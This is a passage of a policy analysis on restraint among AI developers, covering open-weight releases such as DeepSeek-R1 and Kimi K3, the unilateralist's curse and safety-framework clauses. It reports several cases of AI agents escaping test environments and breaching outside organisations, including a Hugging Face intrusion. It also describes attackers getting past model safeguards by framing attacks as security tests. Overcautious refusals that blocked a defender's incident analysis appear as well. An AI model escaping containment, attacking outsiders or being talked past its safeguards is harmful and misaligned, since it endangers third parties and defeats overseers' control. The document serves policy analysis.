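Anyone can download a very large model, but running it is expensive. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 needs 744 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it still needs 372 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary personal computer has. According to The Business Times' *Deepseek ‘AI of choice’ for hackers, who use it to boost attacks*, researchers who track Chinese hackers said in August 2026 that they had not yet recorded an attack using Kimi K3 and thought it too expensive for hackers to run. This is weak evidence that cost is a lasting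 barrier, because Kimi K3 was only weeks old.

An attacker without suitable hardware can rent it, or pay a company that hosts the model. Some steal access instead. In October and November, Amazon observed attackers who stole credentials for AI services and used them to look for more credentials, The Vanguard USA reported. But a company that hosts a model, even an open-weight one, can close an attacker's account. Because hardware is expensive, some users of open models can therefore still be monitored, though probably not states or well-funded groups.

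Open weights also don't reveal the methods that produced them, as Brookings notes, so people who download a model cannot build its successor from the weights alone. If the developer later stopped building new models, users could keep adapting the old one, but they would need their own methods and far more computing power to go much further. A restraint regime can therefore still be useful after a release by delaying the next model.

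The damage an AI agent can do depends partly on the software that connects the model to a computer and lets it run commands. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger comes from this software. Publishing weights doesn't provide it, but ARTEX and similar programs are free.

### The unilateralist's curse

Most developers may be cautious about publishing a dangerous model, but only one has to publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. Several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgment of whether it would do good. The more of them there are, the more likely someone is to take a harmful step by mistake.

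Suppose that *n* developers have equally dangerous models and that publishing any of them would do more harm than good. Each developer independently decides to publish, wrongly, with probability *p*. All of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of ten developers independently has a probability *p* = 0.05 of wrongly releasing the weights, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If the ten face a fresh decision with each of three generations of models, the chance rises to 79 per cent.

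In this model, Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone wants the common good but estimates the value of the step with some random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking the step for a good one. With four people, the chance that somebody takes it is about 50 per cent. The person with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, even if the average estimate is accurate. Real developers may also hope to win customers by publishing, which would raise *p*.

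The formula assumes that developers make mistakes independently. In practice they read much of the same research and may use the same safety tests, so they will often be right or wrong together. The next table keeps *p* at 5 per cent but varies how often all the developers share a single judgment. The rest of the time they judge independently.

| Number of developers | Never share a judgment | Share one half the time | Always share one |
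|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 35% | 5% |

Shared judgment among developers lowers the chance that anybody publishes. But when that judgment is wrong, all the developers make the same mistake and nobody is left to object. The tradeoff is still worthwhile for an irreversible release, because the first publication does most of the harm.

Sharing information also helps if it makes each judgment more accurate. If ten developers exchange test results and this halves *p* to 2.5 per cent, the chance of a release falls from 40 to 22 per cent, even if their remaining errors are independent. A shared test that misses a danger would increase the chance of a release, because it would raise *p* for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues add that sharing can be burdensome, that the parties may not know who else faces the same decision, and that the information may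 itself be dangerous. A developer that explains exactly why its model is too risky to publish may show a rival what to look for. People also often still disagree after seeing the same facts.

Even developers that never communicate can correct for the curse. A developer's choice to publish matters only if all the others hold back, which is evidence that it has overestimated the benefits. It should therefore publish only if its estimate is well above zero. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the threshold should be 0.54 for two decision-makers and 1 for four. In the example with four people and a true value of −1, a threshold of 1 would cut the chance of a mistaken release from 50 to 9 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people would manage such calculations in practice.

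A simpler remedy is to let someone else decide. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) show that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards acting. They prefer deferring to existing laws and institutions, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

A restraint regime could be such an institution. Suppose that seven of the ten developers join and agree not to publish. If the three outsiders each have a 5 per cent chance of publishing, the risk that at least one developer publishes falls from 40 to 14 per cent. But developers that favour openness are the least likely to join. If the three outsiders each have a 20 per cent chance instead, the risk starts at 64 per cent and is still 49 per cent after the other seven have joined. Persuading one of those three to join would reduce the risk more than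 persuading several cautious developers.

Members should also be wary of requiring unanimity. If a treaty needs all ten governments to ratify it and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty fails 40 per cent of the time.

The historical evidence for the argument is mixed. Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. But Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge a magazine's decision in the 1970s to publish the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb as a challenge to nuclear secrecy. A critic, in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, stresses their concession that history doesn't clearly support a rule of conformity. Individuals who ignored a cautious majority have sometimes been right. The 40 per cent figure is worrying only if publication would in fact do more harm than good,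 and AI companies disagree about that.

### The July 2026 letter and its critics

On 24 July 2026, soon after Kimi K3 appeared, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Some American officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models at the time. The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By 2 August, 235 companies had signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

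The signatories concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they still oppose prohibition. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models. Many independent researchers can find and fix faults in an open model, and a few closed models would be single points of failure. Open weights also let small firms build on advanced models without paying frontier prices.

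The letter contains no measurements or cases, so it is better evidence of what the industry wants than of how openness affects security. Its comparison with open-source software is only partly convincing, because the owner of a web server wants to install the repair when somebody finds a flaw, while an attacker who has removed a model's safeguards does not want to restore them.

Both sides also have money at stake. Shepard (2026) notes that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales. In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, published on the day of the letter, Constantin (2026) observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell closed models, had the most to gain from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google signed anyway, which makes their support more credible than Nvidia's, though they gave up little by signing. Neither joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which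 Nvidia and more than 30 other companies formed three days after the letter to build and share security tools.

Zuckerberg defended open models in the Financial Times on 29 July. Il Foglio reports that he warned of AI becoming concentrated in a few groups, and of "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. He doubted that the leading laboratories wanted an open model to succeed. Concentration is a real drawback of restraint, because a regime that permits only closed frontier models lets a few companies decide who may use them. That is a reason to distrust those companies as rule-makers, but it doesn't show whether a particular model is safe to publish. Meta had kept its own Muse Spark model closed, citing security.

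Amodei replied to the letter in a post on Anthropic's website. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said that Anthropic had never sought to ban open weights. He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would be pointless, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

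His main example was biology. He fears that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case, as with the American programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. The speed of vaccine production is documented, but the claim about what models could do is a forecast. Even so, evidence from cyber defence can't settle the whole dispute, because the few months by which open models trail closed ones may be enough to repair software but would do little to prepare for a new virus.

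Amodei proposes compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He accepts that the testing would have to be global and include China. Testing would make the argument less abstract because it could measure a model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond that of models and tools already available to everyone. Anthropic had used a similar idea in June, when it objected that the capability that prompted restrictions on its models was widely available elsewhere. The Next Web observed that the signatories of the July letter were making much the same case.

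### A defender that needed an open model

Both camps discussed an incident from two weeks earlier, in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, stole credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting the attacker's real commands. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that these were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

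The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers. They reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days, by their own estimate, and no stolen credentials left the company. They did not yet know which model the attacker had used. The agents turned out to be running on OpenAI's closed models and to have escaped from a safety test.

The incident is good evidence that an open model can help a defender when closed ones refuse, and that closed models can cause serious harm too. But it is a single case, reported by a company whose business depends on open models. The closed providers could also change the policy that got in the way, for instance by approving security teams in advance. Foerster told Hall that some providers already offer special access to researchers who work on defence. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models.

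When Anthropic's models refused the work, Hugging Face switched to an adequate open model during the same emergency. For a restraint regime, the speed of that switch matters more than who was right, because an attacker who meets a refusal can make the same switch. As open models improve, a member's refusals protect the public less, and the member also loses customers by refusing.

### What the attacks with DeepSeek prove

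Three months after the July letter, which it had signed, the security company CrowdStrike published the best-known case on the other side. Its *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a spying group with links to China. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence companies, in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of the organisations.

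ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek and a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A human operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points, and the techniques were familiar. In one intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens of input. The group had not used AI tools before, as far as CrowdStrike knew, and its list of targets had grown. The campaign is therefore strong evidence that a model from an open-weight developer can help experienced hackers work on a larger scale, though not that it lets them do anything new.

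The campaign is much weaker evidence about open weights themselves. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also sells access to its models, so the name alone does not show whether the group ran a private copy or paid for a service. If it paid, whoever ran the service could have monitored the traffic and closed the account, and a rule against publishing weights would not have prevented the attack. ARTEX can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

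The Vanguard USA reports that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' ARTEX systems, with DeepSeek's Flash models in the lead. An FBI alert of 13 November attributed this to the models' capability, low cost and lack of safeguards when a user presents an attack as a security test. DeepSeek could strengthen the safeguards on its hosted service at any time, but not on copies that people have already downloaded.

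Hackers use closed models too. NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* reports that a separate CrowdStrike study found both DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude in use among four groups active between May and August. The groups relied almost entirely on older versions, and CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers pointed out that newer models can be expensive. An agreement that covered only the strongest models at the time would have missed nearly all the models these hackers used.

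## What happened after DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3?

DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers outside the Seoul commitments, have published model weights that alarmed officials in Washington. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. If outside advances quickly end restraint, signs of this should appear in the weeks after these releases.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the price of a training run

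DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had introduced its own reasoning model, o1, the previous September and hidden most of the reasoning from users, partly to keep competitors from learning from it. R1 shows its reasoning in full. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 narrowly beat o1 at competition mathematics. Its licence lets anyone modify the model, sell it or train other models on its answers. DeepSeek also published a paper on R1's training method and released six smaller models distilled from R1.

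Many newspapers wrote that R1 had cost less than 6 million dollars. That figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of work on Nvidia's H800 chips, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of 2 dollars an hour:

2.788 million × 2 dollars = 5.576 million dollars.

The sum covers the final training run and, as DeepSeek wrote, leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000. These figures are useful for a developer that already has the staff, the chips and a working method, but they are a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend to reach the same point.

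Investors nevertheless feared that cheaper training would mean fewer chip sales, and on 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent. The company lost almost 600 billion dollars in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. The shares had recovered by the summer.

Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry that same day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the model and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later, but Altman had promised it for about that date before R1 appeared, so its release is weak evidence that R1 made the company hurry. This outsider's release had a clearer effect on OpenAI's willingness to publish weights. Altman wrote on 31 January that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models, and in August 2025 the company published its first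 open-weight language models since 2019.

Amodei used the event to argue for export controls in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He wrote that V3 came close to American models that were seven to ten months older, and that its low cost roughly followed the industry's usual downward trend. Developers spend such savings on larger training runs, he argued, so whoever has the most chips will still lead. Opponents of the controls could also cite V3, because DeepSeek had built it with the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to fit within the first American limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales to China of a later chip, the H20, but in July it said that it would allow them again.

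R1 can't have caused everything that followed it. Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI, which required developers to report very large training runs, on the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before the markets reacted. The next day, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to 500 billion dollars on data centres. The US government was therefore already favouring faster AI development before it took much notice of DeepSeek. In February, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published the risk frameworks they had promised at Seoul. The promise required little of them, but they kept it in the month when talk of a Chinese challenge was most intense.

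CAISI later tested DeepSeek's models and found that they trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. It also found that they were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models, so an open model can evidently spread even when it trails its competitors.

### Eleven days in July 2026

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users of its own service on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2, and can take in a million tokens at once, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Zhang (2026) reported in *China’s Moonshot AI Responds to Elon Musk’s Grok 4.5 Claim* that Moonshot suspended new registrations on 19 July because so many people wanted to use K3.

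Markets fell again, though much less than after R1. On 17 July Nvidia was down 1.2 per cent in early afternoon trading, according to Fortune (2026), and SoftBank, whose shares investors often treat as a stand-in for OpenAI, lost 9 per cent. Zhipu fell the most, by almost 30 per cent in Hong Kong. One day's prices are a rough guide, but Zhipu's fall makes sense because a better free model competes most directly with other free models. Other outsiders may therefore feel the pressure before the members do.

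On 22 July Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Stan's *White House* (2026) explains that the GB300 belongs to a line of chips that the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms. Bessent said the same day that he was considering imposing sanctions and adding Moonshot to a trade blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*.

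Moonshot published the weights anyway, on 27 July. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Webster and Xu, *Kimi's Tightrope*), about a hundred times the memory of an ordinary laptop. Moonshot also released a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model efficiently.

Moonshot's release was a poor test of whether threats can stop outsiders from publishing. Bessent had only said that he was considering sanctions. The complaint was about theft and chips, and neither he nor Kratsios publicly offered to drop it if Moonshot kept the weights private. Moonshot had also promised a worldwide audience a release date, and publishing on time had an advantage because later sanctions couldn't undo the release.

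Moonshot also had business reasons to release K3's weights. It lacked the hardware to serve everyone who wanted the model, and releasing the weights let other companies run it on theirs. Krywko (2026) argues in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that this could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's own computers. According to Webster and Xu, the company's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company opened later ones.

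The eleven days between K3's launch and the release of its weights matter for restraint because the model still ran only on servers that Moonshot controlled. Outside testers could examine it, and Moonshot could still have decided to withhold the weights. US restrictions in June had led Anthropic to switch off two models, but the US government had no comparable power over a company in Beijing.

### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

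The answer affects how far Moonshot would slow down if the American leaders paused.

Kratsios did not publish his evidence. He described an internal Moonshot platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. The Russian outlet also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is suggestive, but K3 could have picked up the name from ordinary web pages, since many of Claude's answers are posted online. The finding also doesn't show which version of Claude the text came from.

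The timing makes it less likely that K3 was distilled mainly from Fable. Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July, and K3 appeared 15 days later. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, a research organisation, thought it almost impossible to train a model as strong as K3 on Fable so quickly. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in the short final stage of training, or relied on older Claude models. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems, although his company stood to gain from the charge, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

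The case for copying from older Claude models is stronger. In February, Anthropic had said that Moonshot obtained more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through fake accounts. If each exchange was 1,000 tokens long, they would total 3.4 billion tokens, close to what Epoch AI considers enough to distil a reasoning model, but less than 0.02% of the 20 trillion tokens that Moonshot says it used to train K3. A small set of good worked answers may teach a model to reason, but it can't supply most of what the model knows.

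In September, Anthropic also accused Moonshot of using 5,380 fake accounts to pass users' questions to Claude, nearly 300,000 of them in one case, and then training Kimi on the answers. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* relays the report and notes that most of these questions went to Opus, an older line than Fable. This later evidence, which comes from a competitor of Moonshot, therefore supports the general accusation better than it supports the one Kratsios made in July.

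Moonshot's first public comments on K3 came on 21 July, the day before Kratsios's post, so they weren't a reply to it. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, credited three of the company's own techniques. He said one of them gets as much from 20 trillion tokens of text as other methods get from 40 trillion. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who also pointed to K3's technical innovations and to the lack of evidence for distillation.

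Accounts differ on whether Moonshot denied the charge. Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian summary of CNN's reporting, says the company rejected it, while Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* found no public response when the weights came out. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded", and China's Ministry of Commerce rejected them and argued that distillation is common in both countries, as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* records. Kratsios had also defended "legitimate" distillation. The two governments disagree less about the technique than about whether Moonshot obtained the answers by deceit.

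### How close was K3 to the frontier?

In Moonshot's published scores, K3 was just behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and ahead of them on a few tests. Some outside evidence supported these results. Arena, a company that has people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, found that developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for coding the front end, the part of a website that visitors see. Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote of a "comprehensive catch-up".

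UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' testers, found a much larger gap in hacking. Their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the weights. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. A model must turn each flaw into a working attack, passing a series of milestones on the way. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, scored 24 per cent. But K3 never reached the final milestone, which lets an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The strongest American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

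The other test was a 32-step attack on the simulated company network. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the strongest American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models, but an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once somebody gives it a way in. Their network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack.

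K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public versions have them on. The comparison therefore understates how useful K3 is to an ordinary criminal, who may get more help from it than from a stronger American model that refuses.

The governments called the assessment preliminary, and Moonshot's hosting arrangements had limited the tests they could run. UK AISI planned to test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once it could download the weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* adds that K3 trailed well behind in mathematics too, and suggests that both gaps could be signs of distillation. The US State Department had predicted such a pattern in an April cable, which said that models made by unauthorised distillation match the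 originals on selected tests but not across the board. But a model would show much the same pattern if its developer had concentrated on coding because customers pay for it.

On 7 August The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported a finding by Frontier Security, an American company, that K3 had escaped from a closed environment for cyber tests. The environment came from AISI, which had not commented. Frontier Security's founder, Yaron Singer, said that K3 lacked the guardrails it needed, which made it "a very good hacking model". Unlike the American models that had escaped from tests that summer, K3 did not go on to attack other organisations.

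The episode doesn't prove that open models are harder to contain, because closed models had done worse. But publishing a model's weights changes who has to contain it. When OpenAI's agents escaped, OpenAI could shut them down and rebuild its test environments. Anyone who runs a copy of K3 has to build a secure environment on their own, and Moonshot won't know if that environment fails.

### The licence and the debate over a ban

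Moonshot's licence is less open than DeepSeek's. Companies can run K3 for their own purposes without paying, but a company that sells access to it as a cloud service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if its revenue exceeds $20 million a year. Webster and Xu call this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. They expect Moonshot to ask for a share of the income.

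The condition gave the US government a way to restrict K3 that it might not otherwise have had. Some officials were already considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, had doubted whether the courts would allow one, since downloading a file might count as receiving information, which the law exempts from such controls. A contract with Moonshot is harder to describe that way. Webster and Xu point to two powers that would apply more clearly to such a contract. The Commerce Department can block transactions with companies from "foreign adversary" countries if it finds a national security risk, and sanctions would make any deal with Moonshot illegal for an American company.

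Either measure would have affected the big American hosts but done little about private copies. It also wouldn't have controlled hosts in other countries, which don't need American chips to run the model. Alibaba and Huawei had both adapted their own hardware to K3 by the day after its release, according to Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. A ban might have slowed Moonshot's next model by reducing the company's income, but as a safety measure for K3 itself, it would have removed some of the users who were easiest to supervise.

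American companies disagreed on the question. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", yet OpenAI signed the industry's letter in defence of open weights about a week later. Jensen Huang of Nvidia wanted the country to embrace Chinese models. Bessent had not carried out his threat when the weights came out on 27 July. The chip rule that followed in November addressed the other half of the complaint by also covering chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

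Washington's testing arrangements remained vague. Press reports in August said that the new voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models left out Chinese open ones. The administration kept the rules private, so the public can't check this against the text. A voluntary framework would in any case cover a Chinese developer only if it volunteered. But the government was clearly able to test such models, because CAISI had tested K3 within a week of its launch. It could find out how dangerous an outsider's model was, but it had no way to make the outsider act on the findings. (Moonshot did later reduce the hacking material in the training data for K3.1 Pro, The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported.)

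### The pauses of August 2026

Some members became more cautious in the weeks after K3's release, though it could have given them an excuse to abandon caution. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, the day after Moonshot published K3's weights. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

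A near-frontier open model from an outsider did not make restraint collapse at once, although the simplest version of the racing argument implies that a leader with a shrinking lead will cut its precautions.

The pauses, however, were a response to attacks by the companies' own models. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had found that its models had breached three organisations during tests. As early as 24 July, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) judged that the week's most important news was what a model had done, not the quarrel over whose models to use. A company whose systems have just attacked outsiders has reason to stop whatever its rivals do, because it risks lawsuits, new laws and another attack. Without those incidents, K3 might have pushed the two companies to move faster, but the record doesn't show whether it would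 have.

The pauses also sacrificed little. If a member with a four-month lead stops completely for two weeks while outsiders continue at full speed, it loses half a month, or an eighth of its lead. OpenAI lost less than that because it paused only some of its training. Anthropic made a larger sacrifice when it later decided to move the start of its next training run from November to January, but again the company acted alone.

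No agreement required any of these pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic each chose what to stop, when to stop and when to resume, and neither made its pause depend on the other's. Their behaviour shows that a leading developer will accept a short delay for its own reasons while outsiders advance. A restraint regime would be more demanding, because its members would have to wait for months under a shared rule, perhaps after a year without incidents, while an outsider sold a comparable model to their customers.

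### What two cases can establish

Neither release tested a promise of that kind, because no agreement in force limited the pace of development. Members had little to break.

The number of cases is a further problem. Suppose that a release like R1 or K3 destroys existing restraint with probability *q*, and that the two episodes are independent. The chance that restraint survives both is

(1 − *q*)².

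If each open release by an outsider independently ends restraint with probability *q*, the chance that restraint survives two releases is 25 per cent at *q* = 0.5 and 9 per cent at *q* = 0.7. It falls below 5 per cent only when *q* exceeds about 0.78. Two survivals are therefore good evidence against the claim that such a release almost always ends restraint, but very weak evidence against the claim that it usually does.

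Even this is generous, since it assumes that restraint clearly survived in both cases. Restraint may also weaken over months as companies revise their safety policies, and by then it is hard to separate the effect of one Chinese model from the effects of elections, investors and newer rivals. The choice of cases is also biased, because people remember R1 and K3 for the alarm they caused, and most open releases cause none. A fair count would include those releases and any time a company quietly shortened its tests because a competitor was close, though companies have little reason to publish such decisions.

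## How should members' obligations change when an outsider pulls ahead?

A regime that did limit the pace of development would have to deal with an outsider passing the limit while members keep to it, which never quite happened with R1 or K3. Drafters can settle in advance what happens then with a *conditional obligation*, a commitment whose content changes when a stated event, the *trigger*, occurs. Without such a clause, each member will decide for itself what it still owes the others, probably amid the alarm in the weeks after the outsider's launch.

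### Four designs

In the simplest design, members keep their limits whatever outsiders do. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues works this way. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. An outsider's progress does not loosen these thresholds, because the coalition is supposed to get the outsider to join or suppress its project. No member gains by exaggerating an outsider's progress, and a false alarm does not change the limits. But if an outsider does pull ahead and suppression fails, members fall further behind every month, and some will probably break the agreement or leave it.

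Under full withdrawal, the opposite design, members are free to do as they like once an outsider passes the limit. This may deter a cautious outsider, since passing the limit would release its strongest competitors. But a single false alarm can end the agreement, and a member that wants to leave has a strong incentive to exaggerate what the outsider has done. Members who expect to be released soon will also buy chips and prepare training runs, so the race will start before any outsider passes the limit.

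Under a matching rule, members may advance to the outsider's level but no further. They lose less by staying in the agreement, and they can't use an outsider's small advance to excuse a large one of their own. But matching also produces a dangerously close race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all capabilities are public, a team with no lead over its closest rival can't take any precautions without falling behind. A matching rule therefore needs a second rule that keeps everyone's safeguards in place as the limit rises.

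The last design keeps the limit and adds duties. When an outsider pulls ahead, members must guard their weights more closely, monitor their models more, and give defenders early access to their best systems. This suits dangers that people can prepare for, such as cyberattacks, but offers much less protection against an outsider's model that nobody can control. Members can reverse the measures after a false alarm, but they will have wasted money, possibly a lot. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

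| Design | Who gains by exaggerating | Result of a false alarm | Weakness when the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | Nobody | None | Members fall behind and may quit |
| Full withdrawal | Any member that wants to leave | The agreement may end | All limits go at once |
| Matching | A member that wants a somewhat higher limit | The limit rises to the reported level | Members follow the outsider upwards |
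| Tighter safeguards, same limit | Nobody; members may play the danger down | Extra costs for a time | Members still fall behind |

### What OpenAI may do when a rival is careless

Company policies already contain clauses of this kind, although they concern safeguards more than speed. The most detailed is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. High-level models make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and Critical-level models open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

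If another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. Three conditions then apply:

- OpenAI judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
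- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The third condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably. Suppose we could grade safeguards from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still comply. Only the first condition would keep it higher, and OpenAI itself decides whether it meets that condition. An internal group of its leaders makes a recommendation, management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

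Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it first appeared, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment". It is fairer to compare the clause with having no clause, since a company under pressure could then lower its standards without telling anyone. The duty to announce a change would at least let outsiders object.

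OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were nearing or crossing the framework's thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said there was an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *Path to Astra*, in which OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 announcement of the framework.

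OpenAI announced stricter safeguards that summer, in the weeks after Moonshot released K3, a strong model with weak safeguards. K3 would have been a doubtful trigger for loosening them anyway. To reach OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity, a model must be able to automate attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. The British and American testers had found K3 capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks.

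A harder problem for the clause is that a developer may not know what its rivals do. *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reported that OpenAI said on 30 November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. If so, OpenAI could hardly confirm that a rival's safeguards were worse, or show that its own were still better. OpenAI also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Similar figures from other developers would help show who was ahead, but would not show how good anyone's safeguards were.

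### Anthropic's "significant lead" and Google DeepMind's condition

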